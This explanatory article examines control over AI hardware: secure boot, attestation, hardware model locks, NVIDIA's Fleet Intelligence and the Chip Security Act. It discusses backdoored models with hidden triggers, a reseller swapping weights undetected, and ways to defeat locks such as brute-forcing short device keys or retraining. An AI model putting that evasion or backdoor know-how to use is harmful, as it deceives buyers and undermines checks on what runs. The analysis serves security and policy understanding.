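# Who controls what runs on user-owned AI hardware: vendors, resellers and unauthorised models

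## What determines whether a device will run a model?

Control over user-owned AI hardware means deciding which AI models run on a phone, desktop computer or accelerator (a chip for the heavy arithmetic AI needs) after somebody has bought it. Several parties might want that control. The vendor makes or brands the device and sets its built-in keys, and resellers handle it before it reaches the customer. The owner has paid for it, and a government may have rules about what the owner does with it. On an ordinary computer the owner decides, mostly by default, because the machine has no way to distinguish one model from another. A device refuses models only if somebody has added a check to it.

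Whether a device will run a model depends on what its hardware can do and on what somebody has configured it to block. For example, a vendor might build a small AI computer with 128 GB of memory and install a language model on it, and a reseller might sell it to someone who later wants to replace that model with Gemma 4 31B, which Google gives away. Machines like this exist. D-Central's *Pleb AI Box* describes a small computer that its Canadian seller ships with a language model already running, and HotHardware's *MSI Pro Max Edge AI+ Mini PC Runs 120B Local AI Models* describes a mini PC with up to 128 GB of memory that runs a model with 109 billion parameters at roughly 15 tokens (word fragments) a second.

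### Weights, memory and a runtime

Model weights, or parameters, are the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has them can run the model on suitable hardware. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publication is permanent, because people can redistribute copies and run them on private systems, where the developer can neither monitor nor withdraw them.

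To run a model, the owner needs the weight file and a runtime, a program that reads the file and does the arithmetic. Google lists about a dozen runtimes for its Gemma models and warns that each accepts only certain file formats. Setting this up takes little work. In Hermes, software from the AI developer Nous Research, the user clicks to install a runtime, picks a model from a catalogue, downloads it and clicks "Use".

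After that, the main constraint is memory. Gemma 4 31B has 31 billion parameters, which take up 62 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each, before any overhead. Google puts the actual requirement at 69.9 GB, or 17.5 GB for a version that stores each parameter in 4 bits, with some loss of quality. The smallest Gemma 4 model needs 2.9 GB at 4 bits. These figures cover only the weights, and a long conversation needs more memory. The example machine has more than enough.

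A general-purpose processor will run any model that fits, because nothing it receives shows who trained or approved the model. The runtime sends it instructions such as "multiply this block of numbers by that block", and the weights are just numbers in those blocks. Two models of the same design, one from the vendor and one from a stranger, produce the same instructions with different numbers. If a chip lacks fast circuits for a number format, software can usually imitate them, but the model runs more slowly.

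### The parts of a lock

A vendor who wants the machine to refuse Gemma has to supply the missing information, usually with a digital signature. The vendor computes a hash of a file, a short digest that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and signs the hash with a private key that only the vendor holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the vendor signed this exact file. The signature is evidence only of the file's origin. In *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, a survey from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) warn that approved software may itself be malicious.

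The check is worthless if an attacker can replace the public key. The vendor therefore fixes a key or a circuit in the hardware, called the root of trust, and every later check depends on it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a reference document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, applies the term to components that somebody has to vouch for because the device generates no evidence about them. Anyone relying on those checks has to trust the root without such evidence, which usually means trusting the manufacturer.

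Secure boot extends this trust upwards, one step at a time. Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* describes a sequence in which the hardware root of trust checks the signature on the firmware (the code that starts the machine). Each later component is then checked before it runs, up to the kernel (the core of the operating system). A component that fails its check does not start.

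Secure boot can leave the owner in control. It is switched on by default in NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small AI computer similar to the one in the example, but NVIDIA's *UEFI Settings* explains how owners can switch it off, for instance to run their own boot loader. Owners can also keep it on and change which software it accepts. According to NVIDIA's *DGX Spark UEFI User Guide* (2025), they can add entries to lists of "Authorized Signatures" and "Forbidden Signatures", or delete all the keys and start again. NVIDIA supports only its own operating system on the machine, but owners can try others, according to a reply in the forum thread *Can DGX Spark install 2nd OS?*

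Secure boot also does not check the model. Lenovo's *Secure Boot Configuration* lists firmware, operating systems and drivers as what it covers. A weight file is data, so an operating system that has passed every check will still open it. To control which models run, the vendor would also need an operating system that starts only signed programs and a signed runtime that checks each weight file before loading it. If owners can compile and start their own runtime, they can avoid the check on weights. Apple has met the first requirement on the iPhone, where the hardware prevents the installation of unauthorised apps, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The developer of an approved app still decides whether it will load any weights the user gives it.

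The vendor needs a place to keep keys and run checks where the owner's operating system cannot interfere. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of the processor that the ordinary system can neither read nor change, provides this. On small devices, TEEs usually have little memory, as Oesch and colleagues note, so they are better suited to checking a model than to holding it, and most designs keep only part of a model inside.

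### Reporting and blocking

Attestation is a hardware-based check that establishes which software or model a device is running. By itself, it does not prevent the device from running anything.

*Introduction to the Secure Boot Chain* contrasts two start-up methods. Secure boot verifies the next component before running it, while measured boot only records the component's digest in a safe place so that somebody can examine it later. Measured boot therefore does not block any software.

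Birkholz and colleagues build the same separation into their account of attestation. The device (the "attester") produces signed evidence about itself. A "verifier" compares the evidence with known good values and issues a result. A "relying party" then acts on that result under its own policy, as when a bank's server refuses to deal with a machine it cannot trust. A single company or a single chip can fill all three roles. The effect on the owner of the example machine depends on who writes the relying party's policy. An employer may use the result to keep a laptop with unusual software off the office network. If the vendor writes the policy and the relying party sits inside the machine with the power to stop it, the vendor can use attestation to control what the machine runs.

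Birkholz and colleagues describe one use in which a watchdog timer in protected hardware forces a reboot unless it keeps receiving fresh results on the system's health, to defeat malware that holds a device hostage. The same timer would enforce a vendor's choice of model if the results had to show that the device was running that model. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a blocking design of roughly this kind, which resets the device when the model fails the check.

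Oesch and colleagues call a measurement a snapshot because even an accurate report that the correct model was in storage does not show that the device used it for a later answer. A design that blocks unauthorised models therefore has to repeat its check while the model runs, or monitor the memory that holds the weights.

### Which model, whose permission, where

Proposals for controlling AI hardware often put several kinds of rule under one heading, though they restrict different things.

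| Rule | What it turns on | Effect on the owner who wants Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Allow-list | Which model: only listed models run | Blocked until the list-keeper adds Gemma |
| Block-list | Which model: everything runs except listed models | Free to run it unless the list-keeper has banned Gemma |
| Usage licence | Whose permission: the chip needs a current authorisation to work | Free to run it while the licence lasts; afterwards no model runs, or all run slowly |
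| Location check | Where the chip is | Free to run it, if the machine is in a permitted country |

If the block-list and the allow-list both identify models by hash, altering a single weight gives a model a new hash that is on neither list. Anyone can evade the block-list this way, but an owner who makes a harmless adjustment to an approved model ends up with an unauthorised one. An allow-list is therefore much harder to evade, but it also restricts the owner far more.

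A usage licence here is permission for the chip to operate, separate from the copyright licence that comes with a model. In the offline version that CNAS describes, the chip uses up its licence as it performs operations, then slows down or turns off, regardless of which model it runs. The issuer still has a great deal of power over the machine because it can decline to renew the licence.

Location checks use the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. CNAS presents the method as a way to confirm that a chip is not in China without learning exactly where it is or what it is doing. Like any other attestation, the check only provides information until someone attaches a consequence to the result.

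### Three meanings of "unauthorised"

Unless otherwise specified, an unauthorised model is one that whoever sets the device's rules has not approved. On a locked device, the vendor normally sets those rules. Zhang and colleagues worry about resellers who replace a vendor's pre-installed model with "illegal and unauthorized models". That phrase combines unlawfulness with lack of approval, but their check only looks for the vendor's mark in the model, so a lawful model without the mark fails. The check also doesn't identify who replaced the model, so it can't distinguish a reseller secretly installing a bad model from an owner deliberately installing a better one.

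A model can also be unauthorised because the holder of its rights has not permitted its use. Some developers attach conditions to their weights. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) mentions the OpenRAIL licences, which limit how people may use a model, and the terms that Meta asks users to accept before they download its LLaMA models. LLaMA weights leaked anyway, as the paper notes, and an unlocked computer runs a leaked copy as well as a licensed one.

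The law may also forbid a model, a use of it, or the presence of a chip in a certain country. US export controls are of the last type, so a person running a model on a smuggled chip could be breaking the law even if nobody objects to the model.

The owner in the example lacks only the vendor's approval. Google's terms permit people to adapt Gemma 4 and deploy it in their own projects, and we assume that no law in the owner's country forbids this.

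### Locking the model instead of the device

In much of the technical work on "authorised hardware", the developer alters or encrypts a model so that it works only on certain devices. This protects the developer against copying but does not stop a device from running other models.

Clifford and colleagues built several such locks. Their soft locks leave the model usable elsewhere but slow or inaccurate. One exploits pruning, in which a developer sets some weights to zero so that suitable chips can skip them. The developer fine-tunes the model on the loss

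$$\mathcal{L}(f_{p_1}(x),y)+\lambda\,\big(\epsilon-\mathcal{L}(f_{p_2}(x),y)\big)^2$$

where $f_{p_1}$ is the model at the permitted level of pruning and $f_{p_2}$ the same model at a forbidden level. The first term rewards correct answers at the permitted level. The second pushes the error at the forbidden level towards a high target $\epsilon$, with $\lambda$ setting how much that matters. On CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten classes of image, a small image classifier kept its 93% accuracy at the permitted level and fell to about 10%, which is guessing, at a forbidden level of 25%. A chip without the right circuits can still imitate the permitted form, at roughly half the speed in their test on a language model. Retraining also undid some of the locks: with forbidden pruning at 50%, about five passes through the training data recovered most of the accuracy.

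Their hard locks scramble the weights with a key derived from the device's physical characteristics. One such key is the number of clock cycles a graphics chip needs for a long run of additions. It has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values, and trying one value against their small classifier took 0.3 seconds of processor time with plain encryption. At that rate, an attacker could try every value in under four days. Their improved encryption makes each guess slower, and a larger model would make it slower still. Another key comes from the start-up state of the chip's memory, which varies between individual chips. This key has more than 256 bits, which is too many to guess.

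Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that none of these mechanisms provides security alone, and they exclude attackers who physically hold the authorised hardware, as a buyer does. Other designs rely on a secret key stored in the chip. In *Tessera* (2026), the manufacturer fuses a private key into each device and the developer encrypts the model's key so that only that device can open it. *LLA* (2025) inserts key-controlled units into the model and keeps the key in the accelerator, so that the developer could publish the weights and still control their use. Protecting the key in hardware may not be enough. Oesch and colleagues report that researchers recovered key information from an earlier scheme of this type by studying the locked model and its outputs, without reading the key from the hardware.

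If the vendor of the example machine locks its pre-installed model in this way, the owner cannot copy that model to another computer but can still delete it and install Gemma. Installing Gemma would fail only if Google had locked it to someone else's chips, which would defeat the point of publishing it, or if the machine's manufacturer had burned the pre-installed model's weights permanently into the transistors. This last design is at the far end of the range that *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes. Such a chip has no general-purpose processor to run another model, so the owner would have to buy different hardware to use Gemma.

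## Who controls AI hardware after it is sold?

Several parties handle a machine like the one in the example before its owner switches it on. One company designs the processor, another may build the computer around it, and a third trains the preinstalled model. A distributor or shop then holds the finished machine for days or months, and years later the owner may resell it. Each of these parties can change different parts of the machine, and they make their promises to different people.

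| Party | What it can change | What it typically promises, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Built-in keys, signed firmware, drivers | To customers: no hidden controls. To governments: compliance with export rules |
| Device maker | Secure-boot keys, operating system, installed software | To the buyer: a working machine and a warranty |
| Model supplier | The weights, until it publishes them | To users: the permissions in the model's licence |
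| Reseller | Everything on the disk, and any firmware setting open to the owner | To the vendor: its distribution terms. To the buyer: goods as described |
| Owner | The same as the reseller | To the vendor: the software licence. Sometimes to the exporter: where the chips will stay |
| Second-hand buyer | The same as the owner | Often nothing, until accepting a software licence |

The chip designer keeps control the longest because it holds the private key used to sign the chip's firmware. It can issue new firmware that the chip will accept, and an update could add a restriction that the machine did not have when it was sold. Owners can avoid this by never updating, but then they miss security fixes too. The model supplier loses control much earlier, when it publishes the weights.

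Device makers have sometimes installed software their customers would not have wanted. In 2014 and 2015 Lenovo sold laptops with Superfish, an advertising program that intercepted encrypted web traffic. Lenovo had installed it deliberately, so a check for the vendor's approval would not have blocked it.

Resellers can also make promises that affect the next owner. Martin (2026), a trade journalist, interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois reseller with a hub in Malaysia, for *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Rudometkin was willing to promise the use of NVIDIA's monitoring software, described below, if that helped customers get approval for their chips. A customer of such a reseller would receive hardware that the reseller had already agreed to have monitored.

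### What a reseller can do before the buyer opens the box

A dishonest reseller, of the kind that worries Zhang and colleagues, could replace the model on the example machine by starting the machine from a USB drive, overwriting the weight file with an altered one, and repacking the box. Secure boot does not detect the change. If the altered file is a retrained version of the original model, it has the same size, runs at the same speed, and outputs the same name when asked what it is.

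If the vendor publishes the file's hash, the buyer could compute the hash of their own copy and compare the two. The buyer would have to do this from a separate, trusted drive, because a reseller who has also replaced the operating system can make it display whatever hash the buyer expects. Most people who buy a small computer with a chatbot on it will not make this check.

A reseller has the same powers over the machine as the owner and can use them first. On a DGX Spark, anyone at the keyboard can switch off secure boot or enrol new keys. If the vendor removes those options to stop the reseller, the owner loses them too, unless the machine can detect that it has been sold to the owner.

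Criminals have altered ordinary devices in the supply chain on a large scale. In 2023 the security firm HUMAN described BADBOX, an operation that used cheap Android television boxes, phones and tablets sold with a backdoor in the firmware. Once the buyer connected the device to the internet, the backdoor, based on older malware called Triada, downloaded more software. The operators used this software to commit advertising fraud and to route strangers' traffic through the buyer's home connection. HUMAN counted at least 74,000 infected devices. It concluded that somebody had added the backdoor between manufacture and delivery to resellers, but could not establish who.

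A successor, BADBOX 2.0, was far larger. Google said it had infected more than 10 million devices when it sued the alleged operators in July 2025. In June 2025, the FBI had warned that criminals infected some devices before purchase and others during set-up, through apps that the device prompted the buyer to download. A signature check would help against some of these infections, but not if someone adds the malware at the factory before the maker signs the firmware.

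Governments have done the same thing more selectively. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 describe US intelligence staff intercepting shipments of network equipment, installing implants and sending the boxes on to the customer.

None of these cases involved a replaced AI model, and there seems to be no public report of a reseller secretly replacing one. This is fairly weak evidence that it has not happened, because computers with a language model installed are a new product and an altered model would be much harder to notice than a television box that sends traffic to a strange server. But most criminals have little reason to replace a model. Anyone who can replace the weights can usually also install ordinary malware, which can steal passwords directly. A replaced model is useful mainly to someone who wants to influence its answers.

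### NVIDIA's assurances

NVIDIA designs most of the GPUs (graphics processors, the most common AI accelerators) that governments worry about, and it has made the most explicit promises about them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip. The next month NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, replied in a blog post that the company's GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors. Reber argued that a built-in remote switch would be a weakness for hostile hackers to find. He also rejected the comparison with features for locating a lost phone, saying those are optional software that the user controls.

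NVIDIA kept to this position when it announced its own monitoring software in December 2025. It described the software as an opt-in service that the customer installs and that cannot modify the GPU, and repeated that its chips contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The stated purpose was maintenance, such as finding overheated or failing chips. NVIDIA confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether that could prevent smuggling.

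NVIDIA made the product, now called Fleet Intelligence, generally available for free in May 2026. On 6 November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported that computing providers in Southeast Asia had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official NVIDIA partners. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department. NVIDIA also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the products were still there.

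The announcement came as lawmakers demanded answers about reports that advanced NVIDIA chips had reached China. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) notes that chief executive Jensen Huang was due before the Senate Banking Committee three days after the announcement. Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026) says Bloomberg's reporters saw the overhaul as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. As recently as October, NVIDIA had called the diversion of controlled products "insignificant" when asked about smuggling. The company has not given a start date for the new requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

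The assurances about hardware still hold if read literally, because Fleet Intelligence is software on the customer's server and cannot switch anything off. But the software is no longer always optional. A neocloud in Singapore now has to run it to keep dealing with NVIDIA, so for that customer it no longer resembles the phone feature in Reber's comparison.

Owners also have few ways to check the assurances themselves. The monitoring program's source code is public, but NVIDIA distributes the firmware inside the chip in a form that outsiders cannot easily inspect.

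### What Fleet Intelligence reads, and what it attests

Fleet Intelligence consists of a small program (the agent) that the operator installs on each server and a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. According to NVIDIA, the agent reads power use, temperature, utilisation, memory bandwidth, errors and the condition of the links between chips. It also helps the operator confirm that drivers, firmware and start-up settings match across the fleet. The agent is read-only and does not change the server's configuration.

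The attestation follows the pattern that Birkholz and colleagues set out:

1. The agent asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware and configuration while it is running.
2. The GPU signs them using a certificate on the device, which depends on NVIDIA's root of trust.
3. NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service compares the measurements with reference values that the company generates when it builds the firmware.
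4. The service returns a pass or a fail, which appears on the operator's dashboard. The check runs daily or on demand.

In the terms introduced earlier, the GPU is the attester and NVIDIA is the verifier. The operator used to be the only relying party, and might respond to a failed check by replacing the chip. Under the November requirement, government auditors also use the results, and they can respond quite differently. The software need not change for auditors to use it this way.

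Passing the check shows that a genuine NVIDIA chip is running known firmware in a known configuration, but not what the chip is computing. The data, as NVIDIA describes it, includes nothing that identifies a model, and the reference values describe firmware, so there is no reference value to compare a weight file with. It might be possible to infer from power and utilisation figures whether a cluster is training a model or answering questions, but not whether anyone has approved the model.

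Location is judged separately. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes a judgement based on server data and communication delays, the method explained earlier. Voltgrid News cites an estimate that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. This is usually enough to identify the country, but not the building. Even the country can be uncertain near a border, because a circle of that radius around central Singapore includes the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru.

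Attestation through NVIDIA's service works only on the company's two newest data-centre designs, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Older Hopper chips, including the widely used H100, can report their temperature and utilisation but cannot attest through the service. The attestation signature also protects only the GPU's own measurements. The rest of the data comes from a program on a server controlled by the operator, who may be the one trying to deceive NVIDIA.

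More basically, a smuggler who never installs the agent sends no data. The tool can help an honest operator show that its chips are where they should be. It can also reveal that a chip is missing, if somebody has a list of the chips that should be reporting. It cannot find or disable a chip that has stopped reporting. NVIDIA's main sanction is presumably commercial, such as refusing partner status or further supplies. Coverage is also still partial, as the tool monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, while NVIDIA's own cloud alone has hundreds of thousands.

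### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make such checks a legal requirement. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Committee chairman Brian Mast said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill is meant to keep exported AI chips from the Chinese military.

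The fullest recent text is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Huizenga (2026) offered in June as an addition to the annual defence bill. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips exported to a foreign country or transferred within one. The provision on transfers within a country could cover resales, such as a second-hand deal between two companies in Malaysia.

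The mechanism must reliably show whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip, but it does not have to be electronic. Periodic audits at the customer's site would qualify, as would location checks by signal or an "attestation". Attestation here means a reliable company's written confirmation that all its chips are accounted for, which differs from the hardware attestation described above.

The Secretary could also keep a register of exported chips, with the location and current user of each, and demand the information for it from anyone involved in their design, manufacture, sale or distribution. Resellers would therefore have to provide this information when asked, even if they needed no export licence themselves. In its cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expected companies to have the information readily available, and put the government's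 own cost at $12 million through 2031, mostly for ten extra staff.

The June text does not direct the Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders the chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would stop a chip working outside a set area), or physical changes to hardware for location checks. It also does not direct the Secretary to cover chips that are not designed or marketed for AI data centres, or any chip inside the United States. If its owner lives in Texas, the small AI computer in the example would fall outside the scheme for both of these last two reasons. Anywhere else, it would probably still fall outside because its chip is not designed or marketed for AI data centres.

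These clauses are weaker than prohibitions because they establish only that this law does not instruct the Secretary to demand a kill switch. They leave the Secretary's other powers under export-control law unchanged. The Secretary could also require "enhanced" mechanisms after an assessment due two years after enactment.

Some supporters of tighter control think the bill asks too little. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, rightly points out that an operator who knows when the bill's "periodic" inspections will happen can move smuggled chips out beforehand. Rehman also notes that the original bill required the first mechanisms after 180 days and the committee's version after a year, and that enhanced ones might take about four years. The June text loosened the committee's version further. It says the final rule "may" include a duty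 to report chips that fail verification, whereas the committee's version required one.

As of early December 2026, the Chip Security Act is not law. It is one of three chip-security bills that lawmakers are considering adding to the defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of bills restricting sales of advanced chips to China. This improves the chances of some chip measure passing in December, though the report does not mention the Chip Security Act.

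### Is tracking feasible?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in an interview published on 12 November 2026 that NVIDIA's representatives had privately accepted that they could implement the requirements. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes Foster as saying their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this."

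The evidence for this is one person's recollection. Foster acknowledges that NVIDIA never put anything in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Foster is also promoting a bill. Still, the claim is technically plausible. Foster, who has designed chips, told Reuters in 2025 that much of the necessary technology was already in NVIDIA's products, and independent experts interviewed by the agency agreed. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, quotes NVIDIA as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and adds that prototypes already run on H100 chips.

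The trade associations and the campaigners disagree less than they appear to. Trade associations have asked for validation "at a global deployment scale" before any mandate, and a working prototype does not meet that condition. The campaigners reply that nobody can validate a system at global scale while the industry opposes deploying it. NVIDIA's decision to require foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence considerably weakens the industry's objection, because the company is now running a large trial itself.

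*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, takes a middle position. CSET concludes that location checks are affordable, at a "non-trivial" cost, and would give investigators useful leads, but have significant shortcomings that the debate has neglected. It favours checks by signal, backed by physical inspections. It also recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, and having an independent third party run the servers. If NVIDIA ran the system, it would be reporting on its own customers and would have an obvious interest in the results.

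Foster wants to go further than any of this. The original plan he described to Reuters would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up, but the Chip Security Act left that out. He now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with the licence checked before the chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). This would be what the earlier table calls a usage licence.

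### Licence terms

Vendors also restrict hardware through licences on the software it needs. Someone who buys a GeForce card, NVIDIA's line for gamers, owns the card but only licenses the driver that makes it work. Since late 2017 the driver licence has excluded use in data centres, except for blockchain processing. NVIDIA sells much more expensive chips for data centres, so the clause protects that business. The licence for NVIDIA's CUDA programming tools also forbids reverse engineering the tools' output to run it on other companies' chips.

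Neither clause mentions models. An owner who runs Gemma on a GeForce card at home complies with the first, but a company that runs the same file on the same card in a data centre breaches it. The card works equally well in both places, so NVIDIA has to rely on contract law or its influence over large customers to enforce the clause. The later discussion of owners' rights covers whether such terms bind an owner at all.

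NVIDIA has once gone beyond contract terms and used a technical restriction to limit what a consumer card could compute. In 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up its GeForce cards, it released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected the calculation used to mine Ethereum and roughly halved its speed. NVIDIA applied this to new cards and said it would not slow down cards it had already sold. Within weeks, it accidentally published a test driver without the limiter. This is the nearest precedent for a lock on models, because the limiter restricted a particular use of a card that the buyer owned. Mining was easier to single out, though, because it repeats one distinctive calculation, whereas approved and unapproved language models perform the same calculation.

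### Rules about place, people and models

The newest US government rule, announced by the Commerce Department on 16 November 2026, governs who may use chips remotely. It is meant to stop companies evading export restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Martin reports that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. NVIDIA is applying the remote-access rules worldwide and supports writing them into statute.

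None of the measures described here restricts which model a private owner runs. Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act deal with where a chip is and who has it. The Commerce rule also covers who may access it over a network, and the GeForce licence depends on the type of building the chip is in. A neocloud in Malaysia could comply with all of them and still offer its customers any open-weight model it liked.

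Most rules that do name AI models come from the hardware's owners. In 2025 Texas banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI app from government-issued devices, and other US states did the same. These states were deciding what runs on their own property, as any employer may. The bans don't stop employees from installing DeepSeek's models on their own computers.

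## What harm can unauthorised models do?

A model that the vendor has not approved can harm the vendor, the buyer of the device, or third parties. How to prevent the harm depends on whether the owner chose the model. If the harm depends on deceiving the buyer, telling the buyer which model is running may be enough to prevent it. That won't stop owners who install a model in order to do harm, and a lock would have to override their choice.

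| Who suffers | Harm | If the owner knowingly installs the model | If someone else swaps it unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Damaged reputation | Slight, because the owner knows who chose the model | Real, because the buyer blames the name on the box |
| Vendor | Lost advantage from its hardware design | Possible, if the vendor planned to earn money from its own model | Possible, for the same reason |
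| Buyer | A worse, unsafe or backdoored model | Usually a risk the owner has accepted, unless the download hides something | Serious |
| Third parties | Cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, abusive imagery | The main case | Uncommon, because most attackers have computers of their own |

### Harm to the vendor

If a reseller replaces the model on the example machine with one that gives rude or dangerous answers, the buyer will complain to the company whose name is on the case, and may never learn about the swap. This harms the vendor. The harm mostly disappears when owners replace the model themselves, just as few people blame a laptop's maker for a program they installed on it.

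Zhang and colleagues also want to protect the vendor's investment in hardware. A vendor may have spent years matching its chip and memory to its own model, and an unauthorised model would benefit from that work. But the owner has paid for the chip, and running Gemma on it does not copy the design or help a competitor build one. The vendor loses money only if it took the commercial risk of pricing the device low and relying on later income from its own model, as console makers have sometimes done with games.

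Other vendors treat the freedom to run large models as a selling point. Apple (2026) markets its newest Mac Studio, a desktop computer with up to 512 GB of memory, for local AI. Tsai (2026), in *Mac Studio 2026*, quotes the company's promise that users can "run enormous LLMs [large language models] entirely on device". Most models that need this much memory come from companies other than Apple.

### Harm to the buyer

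A swapped model may be worse than the one the buyer paid for. It may also be unsafe, for instance if its safeguards against discussing suicide methods have been removed and a parent gives the machine to a teenager. The most worrying possibility is a backdoored model, which behaves normally until a trigger chosen by the attacker appears. Oesch and colleagues consider subtle faults that appear only under specific conditions a more pernicious threat than attacks that knock devices out. A coding model might write faulty code only for the employees of one company, which ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal.

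The damage depends on what the buyer lets the model do. A backdoored chatbot can give bad advice, which a careful reader might catch, but a backdoored agent with access to email and files can act before anyone reads its output.

Owners who knowingly install a model can also be deceived about what is in it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, held more than two million public models by 2025, and that users increasingly publish altered versions of other people's models. An owner who chooses to download one of these has not agreed to any backdoor hidden in it. A vendor's allow-list would help if the vendor examined each model well enough to find such backdoors, but nobody can yet do this reliably.

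### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Harm to third parties depends mainly on how capable the freely available models are. In late 2026 the best of them are about three to seven months behind the best closed models, depending on the skill and the measure used. Closed models are those that people can use only through the developer's service.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open-weight model with the first closed model to reach the same score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its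 weights came out on 4 November, and the lag will grow each day until somebody publishes a better open model. The comparison leaves out models that laboratories have built but not released.

Other estimates of the general gap are similar. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates it at about 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete.

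The gap in hacking ability looks somewhat wider. Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) puts GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, six to seven months behind closed models. AISI also tested the previous version, GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks, it matched closed models released four months before it. On a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models appear to be catching up on cyber. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, likewise puts GLM-5.2's cyber ability level with that of a closed model from four months earlier.

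### What fits on hardware a person can buy

The leading open-weight models are too big for most people's computers, but an ordinary buyer can run a smaller one, such as Qwen3.8-27B from the Chinese company Alibaba.

It has 27 billion parameters, which would take up 13.5 GB at exactly 4 bits each. The actual 4-bit files are larger, at 16.1 to 19 GB according to Popular AI (2026), in *M6 Mac mini vs M5 Pro vs M5 Max vs M5 Ultra*, because they contain scaling factors and keep some parameters at higher precision. The model also needs memory for the conversation. In 16 of its 64 layers it stores two sets of numbers (keys and values) for every token it has read. Each set has 4 groups of 256 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes:

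$$16 \times 2 \times 4 \times 256 \times 2 = 65{,}536 \text{ bytes per token}$$

A conversation of 32,768 tokens, roughly the length of a short book, takes about 2.1 GB of memory. The model and conversation together take 18 to 21 GB, not counting the memory the runtime uses, so a computer with 32 GB can hold them and still run its operating system. At the model's maximum of 262,144 tokens, the conversation alone would take 17 GB, and the computer would run out of memory.

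Daring Fireball's *Memory and Storage Configurations and Pricing for the New Mac Minis* (2026) lists Apple's M6 Mac mini at \$900, plus \$400 for 32 GB of memory. Anyone with \$1,300 can therefore buy a machine that runs this model privately. The 128 GB machine in the example would run it at higher precision.

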